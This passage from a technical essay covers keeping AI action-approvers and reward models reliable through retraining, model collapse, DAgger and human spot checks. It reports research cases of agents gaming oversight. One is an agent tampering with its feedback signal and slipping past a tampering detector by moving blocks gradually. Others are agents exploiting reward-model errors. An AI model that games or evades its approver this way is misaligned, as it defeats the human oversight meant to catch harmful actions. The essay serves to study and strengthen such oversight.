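In the slow loop, developers use the approver's verdicts to train the next version of the agent or of the approver itself. Errors then accumulate over rounds of training, and ending a session doesn't clear them.

### Training an agent against a fixed approver

The Road Runner program learned to exploit a fixed classifier, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar problem with a reward model. The researchers trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. The reward model learned from people who watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair.

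Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting human comparisons of clips as the program improved. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The researchers attribute the poor results to distribution shift. The early clips show a beginner's play, and a reward model trained on them learns only part of what makes good play.

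The labels in this variant were synthetic, generated from the game's true score, so human inconsistency can't explain this failure. In the main experiments, labels from people worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse on most of the Atari games, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

One reply is that nothing kept the Pong program close to its starting point. Developers who train language models usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. They measure the distance by the *KL divergence*, the average of log(q/p) over the new model's outputs, where q and p are the probabilities that the new and starting models, respectively, give an output. But such a penalty would have been little help in Pong, because the program began with random weights and staying close to them would have meant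 playing badly. The reply is stronger for language models, which can already write well before RLHF begins.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations to the comparisons, and their method beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games. They still reported *reward hacking*, in which a program earns high predicted reward for behaviour that people don't want. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that true reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalls or falls as training continues to raise the predicted reward. That study used a second reward model in place of human judges.

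Uesato and colleagues measured how badly a fixed classifier can fail once an agent trains against it. Their agent collects apples in a simulated 3D world that stores its feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can raise its score by pushing them. The researchers trained a network to detect this tampering, and it caught every case by an agent that had not trained against it. They then penalised a new agent according to the detector's output and ended an episode whenever the detector was more than 50% confident of tampering. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for an agent trained without the detector, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without being cut off.

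### What training does to rare mistakes

The worked example of an approver that wrongly allows one in 5,900 actions can be extended to training. Suppose an allowed action earns a reward of 1 and a blocked one earns 0, and developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best agent under this rule proposes each action with probability proportional to

p(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

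where p(a) is the action's original probability and r(a) is its reward.

If approval is the only reward and β is small, the agent stops proposing actions that the approver blocks. Wrongly allowed actions remain at about one in 5,900. But the approver's miss rate rises from 17% to nearly 100%, because the only harmful actions the agent still proposes are the ones the approver misses.

The result is much worse if the missed actions also help the agent finish its tasks, as dying in the corner helped the Road Runner program score points. Suppose these actions earn an extra 0.5 and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies their weight by e⁵, or about 148, relative to other allowed actions, so that one action in 40 is wrongly approved, while the error rate on the old recordings stays the same.

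This takes a KL divergence of only about 0.1. Drawing two samples from a model and always keeping the better one gives a divergence of about 0.19. KL divergence is an average, so a rare action can become far more common without affecting it much. A penalty that keeps an agent's general behaviour close to the original is therefore weak protection against a rare mistake that earns high reward.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, but its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The model was still very close to its starting point at step 45, with a logged KL divergence below 0.01. On 320 examples, its accuracy was 43 points lower after training than before, and its answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

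Not every error in a reward model leads to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that rates everything too highly by the same amount. It ranks outputs exactly as the true reward would, so choosing the top-rated output does no harm. True reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which outputs a reward model overrates.

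### How much optimisation the labels can support

More human comparisons make a reward model harder to exploit, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a search for the best response. Every possible response has a true quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A labeller compares M pairs of responses, and any given prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant. If K is the limit on the KL divergence, then the average improvement in true quality is at most

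σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about the rest. Even a trainer who knew the exact quality of those 2pM responses could do no better than pick the best one. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

The labels limit the improvement to 3.9σ when pM = 1,000, and to 5.4σ with a thousand times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the labels and a larger K risks exploiting the reward model's errors. At these sizes, doubling K safely therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

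Tests of the formula used up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, to train much smaller reward models. The formula fitted the measured improvements closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, and it also held when random noise was added to the labels. However, all the labels came from an AI model, and random noise doesn't reproduce the systematic mistakes that people can make, such as approving by reflex when tired.

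Developers can also update the reward model by retraining it on new human feedback. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each further round helps less.

### When each approver learns from the last

Training the next approver on the current approver's verdicts avoids the expense of new human labels, but it risks *model collapse*, in which models get worse over successive rounds because they learn from earlier models' outputs.

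Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, work this out for linear regression. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them. A first model estimates the weights from N₀ examples with noisy but otherwise correct labels. It then labels N₀ new inputs, again with some random noise, and a second model learns from these labels. After n such rounds, a final model trains on N examples labelled by the latest model. If every model has more than enough examples to estimate d weights, the final model's expected squared error is approximately

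σ²φ/(1 − φ) + nσ₀²φ₀/(1 − φ₀),

where φ = d/N, φ₀ = d/N₀, and σ² and σ₀² are the variances of the label noise in the final training set and in the earlier ones.

The first term is the ordinary error of a model trained on correct but noisy labels. The second term grows in proportion to n, because each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds an independent error, which is about the same size in every round. In one simulation, d is 300, N₀ is 600, N is 1,000, σ is 0.1 and σ₀ is 0.2. The ordinary error is then 0.0043, and each round adds 0.04. After ten rounds the total error is about 0.40, or 94 times the ordinary error.

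This growth has a different cause from the growth with the horizon T. Within a session, error grows because the approver's mistakes lead to unfamiliar states. In the regression, the inputs come from the same distribution in every round, and error grows because the labels are noisy. If there is no noise and each model has enough data, the error doesn't grow. An approver's verdicts are noisy in this sense if the same action can get different answers, as happened when researchers ran Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 actions.

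Too little data causes a similar decline even without noise. If each model is trained on new inputs but with only half as many examples as weights to estimate, it retains about half of what the previous model learned. After five rounds, about 3% remains.

The two kinds of growth can combine. Suppose an approver's error rate ε rises by δ with each round. After n rounds, the T²ε bound becomes T²(ε + nδ). With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001, the bound doubles from 10 to 20 after ten rounds. This is only an analogy, because the regression measures squared error, while ε is the rate of wrong verdicts.

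### Keeping the original human decisions

Dohmatob and colleagues assume that developers discard the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, use the same kind of regression but keep all the data, including the original set. The error then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow.

By round k, the training set is k times as large as in the first round, and the latest model's labels make up 1/k of it, so that round adds about 1/k² as much error as the first. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays below about 1.65 times the first round's error. It would grow without limit if every round added the same amount. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives a more exact version of this sum. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) covers the case in which a fixed share of each round's labels is correct and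 the previous model supplies the rest.

The table applies these results to a regression with 300 weights and 600 new examples per round. It gives each error as a multiple of the error after the first round.

| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 labels from the latest model | 10 | 100 | Grows in proportion to n |
| Labels from the latest model only, with 600 more each round | 2.1 | 3.3 | Grows with log n |
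| 60 correct labels and 540 from the latest model | 4.6 | 5.3 | Levels off at 5.3 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.3 | 1.4 | Levels off at 1.4 |

Keeping everything works best here, although the original labels make up only 1% of the training set after 100 rounds. By then the set contains 60,000 examples, so comparing it with a fixed 600 isn't entirely fair. But size alone isn't enough, because the training set in the second row is just as large and the error still grows without limit once the original labels are gone.

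Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. Test error rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. With photographs of faces, keeping all the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost rarer details such as glasses.

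Losing rare details is the more worrying result for an approver, because dangerous actions are rare too. An approver could stop recognising one kind of dangerous command while its average error barely changed. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) presents a method for predicting this kind of loss in generative models. It uses measurements from a single round to estimate the chance that a model will later produce too few examples of a rare group, given a fixed mix of new real data and the previous model's outputs.

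Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, prove a minimum share of human data that each round needs to prevent collapse. They argue that an earlier minimum can become meaningless for models with very many possible outputs, because it relied on ordinary geometric distance, which compares probability distributions poorly. A more suitable distance changes the required share.

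These results suggest that developers should always keep the decisions people made when they supervised the agent themselves. But these decisions protect only against random errors. If tired users approved dangerous commands by reflex, keeping their decisions preserves the mistake. Old decisions also can't show what people would think of a new kind of action that a retrained agent proposes.

### When the agent shapes the reward model's training data

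In many RLHF systems, unlike in the regression, the inputs depend on the models, because developers retrain the reward model on judgments of the current agent's outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this loop as a game in which the agent moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the agent's outputs.

A change to the agent affects its future reward by changing both the outputs that the reward model scores and the data that the next reward model learns from. The full gradient, which gives the direction of fastest improvement, therefore has a term for each effect. Standard RLHF treats the reward model as fixed, so it omits the second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call the *parameter-steering* term.

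In a simplified form, including this term amounts to replacing the predicted reward r with

r − c(r − U),

where U is the rating a person would give, and c is larger for outputs whose own score changes more when the reward model trains on them. For example, suppose one answer has a predicted reward of 8 but deserves 5, and another has a predicted reward of 6.5 but deserves 7. Standard training prefers the overrated answer. With c = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 6.5 and 6.75, so training prefers the better one.

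Without the correction, an agent may keep moving towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining on those outputs can then reinforce the errors, a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. Even accurate labels in each round may not repair the reward model. In the group's small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger one often helped a good deal. In the main simulation, the reward model also trained on only the 50 most recent examples and received five new ones per round, so each label dropped out after ten rounds.

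The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term. One version requires access to the true preferences when choosing outputs. A more practical version compares the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an output's score, the old score was probably too high, so the method lowers the score further.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of a Llama model stood in for the human judge, and only the final layer of the reward model could change. Another AI model then compared how the trained models answered 817 questions.

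In this test, which used no human labels, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard RLHF on 440 questions and lost on 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. The practical version won on 242, lost on 201 and tied on 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties. The stronger result may partly reflect extra information, since that version had access to the judge's preferences between the answers it was choosing from. The practical version's lead is small and needs repeating on a larger scale.

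The correction also depends on labels from outside the loop. If the approver's own verdicts become the labels, U equals r by construction and the correction is zero. The approver then appears to have no errors, and an agent trained with FPO would exploit its actual errors as readily as one trained without FPO.

### Selection over many rounds

The random errors that cause model collapse partly cancel when developers keep all the data, but a consistent preference in the approver does not. Suppose developers train each new agent only on actions that the approver allowed, and the approver wrongly denies 40% of actions that use one harmless method but only 0.4% of those that use another. If the two methods start out equally common, the first makes up less than 1% of actions after ten rounds of training, even though the approver's error rates stay the same.

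*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of selection with two curators. An owner chooses which of a model's outputs to train on, the retrained model produces new outputs, and the public chooses which of those to keep and share. Each curator draws a small pool of outputs and selects one with probability proportional to e^(reward), so the curator usually selects a better output but sometimes a worse one.

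If this continues indefinitely, the result depends on how far the two agree about which outputs are best:

- If they agree completely, every output except their shared favourites disappears at an exponential rate.
- If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and among those the public's preferred ones.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two curators' favourite outputs differ, no process of this type can have three desirable properties at once: preserving outputs that only one curator favours, giving both curators equal influence, and reaching the same result from every starting point. Repeated selection removes whatever only one curator favours. Acting first gives the owner more influence. Selection can't change the proportions among outputs that both curators like equally, so those proportions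 still depend on the original model.

A model approver that filters training data before people see it is in the same position as the owner. People who review the remaining actions can remove the ones it wrongly approved, but they can't restore the harmless actions it wrongly denied, because they never see those.

The theory assumes that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly and that preferences never change. The experiments used formulas as curators instead of people. In one, which selected GPT-2's responses by word count, the owner's formula favored three or four words and the public's favored five or six. The responses settled at around four. This fits the prediction that the owner sets the limits, but an ordinary compromise between the two would also have been close to four.

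Adding outside examples to the training data can weaken this drift. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) cites theory in which adding reference data to each round keeps repeated curation stable under certain conditions.

All of this concerns a single model that learns from its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (ICML 2026) considers several models that train on one another's outputs. For a single model, the theory predicts that human curation always improves alignment with people's preferences. With several models, a change to one affects the others, whose outputs then become training data for the first. This can weaken or even reverse the benefit of curation, so that a developer's careful selection eventually makes its own model worse. The paper supports this analysis with experiments on simplified models, image generators and language models.

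Coding agents could form such a network. One company's agent writes code and commit messages that end up in public repositories, and another company trains a model on them. A developer that tests the loop using only its own models would miss this effect.

### Asking about actions the agent did not take

An agent can also interfere with the approval signal directly, as the apple-collecting agent did when it pushed the blocks. Uesato and colleagues designed *decoupled approval* to remove the reward for such interference. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only that approval.

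Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent gets 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and tampers in 10% of steps. When it asks about the honest action, it receives 1 in most steps and 11 in the steps where it tampers, for an average of 2. When it asks about tampering, it receives 0 or 10, for an average of 1. Tampering raises both averages by 1, so the honest action still scores one point more.

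Uesato and colleagues tested the method with two learning algorithms. Asking about a separate action cut the share of episodes with tampering from 18% to 6% with one algorithm and from 26% to 12% with the other. The ideal agent, which learned from true rewards it couldn't alter, also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident.

Even without decoupling, the approval agents tampered much less than the ordinary agent, whose tampering rate was 78%. They learned only from approval of the current action, so they had no reason to set up opportunities to tamper later. FPO, by contrast, makes an agent take account of how its outputs will change the reward model. This helps when the labels are accurate, but if an agent could influence the labels, FPO could reward it for doing so.

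The approver in these experiments was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it could give unlimited accurate ratings. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. People may also find it harder to judge an action that the agent never carries out, because they have to imagine its effects.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, so it doesn't cover an action that improves the ratings of similar actions more than others. Model approvers are vulnerable to this because they can treat an earlier approval as a precedent. An agent that deletes one file and then asks about deleting another could get a better rating because of the first deletion, even though it drew the two actions independently.

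Decoupling also doesn't correct the approver's honest mistakes. If the approver overrates some kind of action, the agent will learn to favour that kind of action whether it asks about the actions it takes or about others.

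## Retraining on human labels of the system's own states

An approver that overrates some kind of action will keep doing so until people correct it. DAgger, the method that stopped the kart from falling off its track, has an expert label the states that the learner itself reaches, which are missing from recordings of the expert.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues give the method as a short loop:

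1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial learner.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy, which follows the expert with probability βᵢ at each step and the current learner otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy for a number of sessions of T steps.
4. For every state in those sessions, record the action the expert would take there, regardless of who was in control.
5. Add these records to the dataset and keep everything from earlier rounds.
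6. Train the next learner on the whole dataset, then go back to step 2.
7. After N rounds, return the learner that performs best in validation.

The learner's actions affect which states get labeled, but the expert provides every label, so the learner is never trained to repeat its own mistakes.

The expert usually has full control in the first round (β₁ = 1), which makes that round ordinary behaviour cloning. Developers can then reduce β gradually or set it to zero at once. A gradual reduction wastes fewer labels on the odd states that a poor early learner gets into. But while the expert still takes some of the actions, the recorded states differ from those the learner would reach alone. In the proof, this difference becomes small only once β is well below 1/T.

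A Mario stage takes about 150 decisions. If β halves every round, it falls below 1/150 in the ninth round, but if it shrinks by only 10% a round, it doesn't get that low until the 49th. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds, and the system learned more slowly on the 10% schedule. They report that dropping the expert after the first round often works best.

### The same loop for an approver

Developers first train an approver on sessions that people supervised. They then let it approve actions in new sessions and keep the complete logs. They draw a random sample of decisions from these logs and show a person what the approver received for each one: the user's request, the log up to that step and the proposed action. The person answers "allow" or "block" without seeing the approver's verdict. The developers add these answers to all the earlier ones, retrain the approver and repeat the process with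 new sessions. Here β is the share of live decisions that a person makes instead of the approver.

In the repository example, the sample might include a state where the server branches have just disappeared and the agent proposes deleting the build configuration. Training on the human label "block" then teaches the approver that its earlier approval doesn't justify approving this deletion.

Santana describes the expert in DAgger as saying whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done instead. An approver has only two possible verdicts, so disagreeing with one already identifies the correct one, and labeling takes little effort. The labels also show how often the approver errs on its own states.

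However, a random sample contains few wrong approvals, which are the mistakes that matter most. At the rates in the earlier worked example, 10,000 labelled decisions would include about 40 wrong denials but fewer than two wrong approvals. The loop would therefore soon reduce wrong denials but take much longer to make the approver safer, unless the developers chose the cases more selectively.

### Why the loss grows in proportion to T

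The handover argument given earlier led to a bound of μTε, with ε measured on the learner's own states. To prove it, let πₖ be the policy in which the learner decides the first k steps and the expert the rest. Then π₀ is the expert, π_T is the learner, and the difference in their total costs splits into T parts:

J(learner) − J(expert) = [J(π₁) − J(π₀)] + [J(π₂) − J(π₁)] + … + [J(π_T) − J(π_{T−1})].

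Consider the part that compares πₖ with πₖ₋₁. Under both policies the learner decides the first k − 1 steps, so they arrive at step k in the same states. Both also leave everything after step k to the expert. They differ only at step k itself, where the learner picks a different action from the expert with some probability εₖ. When it does, the extra cost is at most μ, the recoverability limit, which Ross and colleagues write as u. Each part is therefore at most μεₖ, and adding them up gives

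J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + μTε,

where ε is the average of ε₁ to ε_T.

The bound depends heavily on μ, which is at most 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the expert. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, μ is close to T and the bound is T²ε again.

### Why some learner in the sequence does well

The bound is useful only if some learner has a low error rate on its own states. Retraining doesn't obviously produce such a learner, because every retrained learner can reach new states and make new mistakes there. Ross and colleagues resolve this question with a result from *online learning*, the study of learners that must choose a policy before seeing the data that will test it.

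Suppose β is zero and each round of DAgger counts as a test of this kind. The current learner runs, and its loss for the round is its error rate on the states it reaches. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, on the states from all N rounds. The *average regret*, γ_N, is the learners' average loss minus ε_N. A method is *no-regret* if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows.

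Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method when the training loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl around a single lowest point. By round i, the newest states make up only 1/i of the data, so including them moves the lowest point by an amount of order 1/i. The learner that just ran was therefore nearly as good as one fitted with the new states included. Over N rounds, these shortfalls add up to roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or about log N, so the average regret is of order (log N)/N.

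The lowest of N numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one learner in the sequence has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. For example, if the best single policy would have erred on 0.1% of all the states and the average regret is 0.05%, some learner errs on no more than 0.15% of the states it reaches. Developers who can't tell which learner this is can pick one at random, and the same bound holds on average.

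Together with the handover proof, this limits the extra cost to μTε_N plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT. Far fewer rounds may be enough in practice. A lap of the kart track took about 1,000 decisions, and after five rounds the learner almost never fell off.

By this argument, the old labels also matter, because an approver trained only on the latest round's labels could learn to avoid one kind of mistake but forget how to avoid another, then do the reverse in the next round.

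The online-learning result holds even if the test changes arbitrarily between rounds, which makes it relevant to the slow loop. If developers also retrain the agent each round, and each approver is tested on its own round's agent, the approvers' average error rate still stays within γ_N of the best single approver's. But this doesn't guarantee that any of them will do well with the next agent. ε_N may also be higher, because a single approver now has to fit the proposals of many different agents.

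### What the guarantee needs

DAgger needs sessions that developers can repeat many times, even when the learner fails. The racing game allowed this by putting the kart back on the track after every fall.

This method also needs a reliable expert, because it treats every label as correct. The testers who let most of Anthropic's planted commands through would have taught an approver to do the same. People who label logged decisions afterwards may be more careful than users, because they aren't waiting for an agent to finish their own work, but they may also know less about what the user wanted.

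The learner must be able to fit the labels, since ε_N can't fall below the error of the best available policy. More labels wouldn't have helped the approvers that Yang and colleagues tested, which usually lacked the rule that made an action wrong. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss. The linear models used in both games met this requirement, but the neural networks behind language models don't, so for them the no-regret argument gives reason for optimism but no guarantee.

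The last condition is a small μ, which an approver can't count on when some of the actions it judges are irreversible.

### Coding agents that learn from a larger model

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that fix reported bugs in real software projects. The students were language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a coding model with 30 billion. Either the student or the expert acted at each turn, and the expert's share of turns fell over time. The expert labelled every turn.

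Li and colleagues compared this with three other ways of training the same students. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on the expert's successful sessions. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards a whole session based on whether the final fix passes the tests. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and training moves the probability it gives each word fragment towards the expert's. The table shows what share of 466 tasks each student solved. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug reports.

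| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is about 18 tasks for the smaller model and 17 for the larger. Luck could explain part of a lead that size, but DAgger also came first at both sizes on 100 tasks held out from the training collection. The comparison with GRPO is less fair because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods could use 2,338.

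A second measurement bears more directly on distribution shift. Li and colleagues let the smaller student work on 100 tasks and measured how far its choices diverged from the expert's in the states it reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, apparently because more training on the expert's sessions made the student worse in its own. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This version of DAgger didn't aggregate data across rounds, because each round trained the student only on that round's data.

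In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student model start each session, then had an expert model take over at a random turn among the first 30. They kept only the sessions that ended in a working fix. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 36.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks after training on 3,000 complete expert sessions. It solved 40.0% when 961 of about 3,000 training sessions were handover sessions. Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains over plain imitation of 14% for a smaller model and 13% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

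To see how the shift develops within a session, they also converted the session histories of students and experts into lists of numbers and measured the distance between the two groups at each turn on ten tasks. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly, even though the students had already trained on the expert's sessions.

The handovers also provide rare evidence on whether an agent's bad start can be recovered from. The larger student solved 36% of its training tasks alone. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over partway, the two together solved 62.3% of a set of tasks that Claude had solved before. Many of the student's bad starts were therefore recoverable, as expected when the work is reading and editing files in an isolated copy.

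Lauffer and colleagues normally trained the student only on the expert's part of each session. When they also included the student's own turns, the larger student solved 31.8% of the tasks, barely more than the 31.2% it had solved before any of this training. An approver should likewise learn from people's labels of its sessions, not from its own verdicts.

Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't carry over to their method. They gave up labels at each step partly because a project's tests can be run on a finished session but not on a single corrected step.

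### Mistakes that show only later

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* that DAgger is unsuitable for language-model agents. It requires the expert to judge every step immediately, but many steps can be judged only after a tool returns its result or the task ends. It also assumes the expert is always right.

In their alternative, SCoRe, the student finishes the whole task first. If the answer is wrong, a larger teacher model reads the session, finds the earliest error and replaces that one step. The student then continues from there, and the researchers keep the corrected session only if it ends in the right answer. With the same number of training tasks, a student with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.1 points on eight reasoning benchmarks, against 43.0 after behaviour cloning. Adding reinforcement learning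 that started just before the corrected steps raised this to 52.3, slightly above the 51.1 of the 72-billion-parameter teacher.

Li and colleagues found that labels at every turn helped their coding agents, which counts against the strong form of this objection. The concern is still serious for an approver, because a person who looks only at the command that deletes the server branches may see nothing wrong with it. The mistake becomes visible when the build fails, and reviewers who read the complete session could trace the failure back to the first wrong approval.

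If reviewers use hindsight to block an action because of something nobody could have known at the time, the approver cannot learn to distinguish that action from acceptable ones and may become stricter. The useful label is the one an attentive person would have given with the information available at that step. SCoRe's check on its teacher is also hard to copy, because a session can end well despite a wrong approval.

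Lyu and colleagues prove that the extra cost under SCoRe grows only in proportion to the length of the session. They describe the result as conditional, and an important condition here is that whenever the student picks the same action as the teacher, its cost at that step is no higher than the teacher's would have been, which in effect sets μ to 1. This holds if the cost counts wrong choices, but not if an earlier mistake keeps doing damage, since a student that behaves perfectly after deleting the branches still doesn't have them.

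### Retraining a learned judge

An approver is a judge, and two studies retrained learned judges on the situations those judges had helped to create.

In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how a person would correct a robot's action, for instance "more to the left". The model corrects an action, then corrects the result, repeating this until the changes become tiny. Each correction takes the action further from those in the training data, so the predictions get less reliable and the errors compound. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collected feedback on the corrected actions, added it to the dataset and retrained the model. They also capped the total change, because the corrections were unstable without a limit.

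The method worked for small problems. Rotating a walking robot's laser readings by 15 degrees cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, and a feedback model trained on 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a building very unlike the training environment, the model made the robot perform worse. The robot reached its goal 68% of the time without corrections, 65% when the model could change its direction by up to 60 degrees and 61% when the limit was 180 degrees, and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. Results got worse with the higher limit even though the model had trained on its own corrected actions. When Schiavi and colleagues replaced the model with the planning program that had supplied the labels, raising the limit helped, and the robot succeeded 93% of the time with the 180-degree limit.

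The other study concerns the slow loop. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the full RLHF cycle four times. In each round, the current language model answered each of 1,000 prompts twice, and a judge compared the answers. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons, then trained the language model against it. They tried three ways of using the comparisons from earlier rounds: discarding them, sampling equally from every round to keep the total the same, and pooling everything.

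Pooling gave the highest true reward, but by the last round it also gave the reward model four times as much data. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more labels rather than from keeping old ones. After a single round, true reward fell below zero under heavy optimisation. All three approaches avoided this, but the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

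Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Correcting a reward model doesn't by itself repair an agent that has already learned to exploit the old one.

The group cites a theorem under which repeated retraining would settle on a reward model that further retraining doesn't change. The theorem assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the agent's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this assumption, because a slight change in the rewards can make a very different behaviour the best one.

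Some developers refit the judge continuously instead of in separate rounds. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found that the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the reward stayed frozen, and proposes continually refitting the reward on the model's current answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its judge at the start of each training step, before the judge scores anything, so that the scores don't lag behind the model. But in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple continuous updating soon drove a reward model's accuracy down towards chance, and the language model ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. Updating helped only when the researchers balanced the updates.

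In most of these experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of a person. A planner labelled the Mario states, larger language models corrected the coding agents, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in Wolf and colleagues' work. Unlike a person, a program can give feedback on demand without fatigue. A person did label the kart's states. Schiavi and colleagues also gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes for a test on a real robot, but they used these to guide the robot's early training rather than to correct a finished policy. None of these experiments had people label an approver's decisions and then measured its wrong approvals over several rounds.

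### What aggregation changes and what it leaves

In the fast loop, aggregation replaces T²ε with μTε if its conditions hold. It trains the learner in the states that follow its own mistakes, so that one mistake no longer makes the next more likely. For an approver, this brings h′, the higher rate of wrong approvals after a first one, back down towards h. In the slow loop, aggregation supplies labels from outside the loop. Without them, a reward model can reinforce its own errors and end in alignment collapse.

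Aggregation doesn't make a harm end sooner. In the worked example, the average loss from harms that persisted to the end of a 1,000-action session was about 80. If retraining halved the rate of wrong approvals, the loss would fall to about 41, but doubling the session length would still nearly quadruple it.

The labels also arrive after the approver's decision has taken effect. A reviewer who marks the deletion of the server branches as wrong improves the next approver, but the branches are already gone. DAgger's bound doesn't count this harm, because it covers only the resulting learner, not the sessions that produced the data. Suppose developers ran 20 rounds of 100 sessions, each with 1,000 reviewed actions. If the approver kept making one wrong approval per 5,900 actions, about 340 would take effect during those rounds.

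Developers can avoid this by keeping people in control and only logging what the approver would have said, but then β stays at 1, every state comes from a supervised session, and the guarantee is again T²ε. The states that follow a wrong approval occur only if a wrong approval takes effect somewhere. A sandbox with a copy of the repository and a stand-in for the shared server lets that happen safely, but what the approver learns there applies to real sessions only to the extent that the sandbox resembles them, including the fact that a colleague still needs two of the branches.

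## Random and scheduled human checks

Retraining requires human labels for decisions the approver has already made, and people can label only a small share of them. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an Arbital essay on supervising AI systems, Paul Christiano proposes choosing a very small share at random.

### A person consulted by coin toss

Each time the system needs a human decision, it flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example, the coin comes up heads once in 100,000 decisions on average. The system sends a person the context and asks for an answer only when the coin comes up heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin had come up heads and acts on that prediction.

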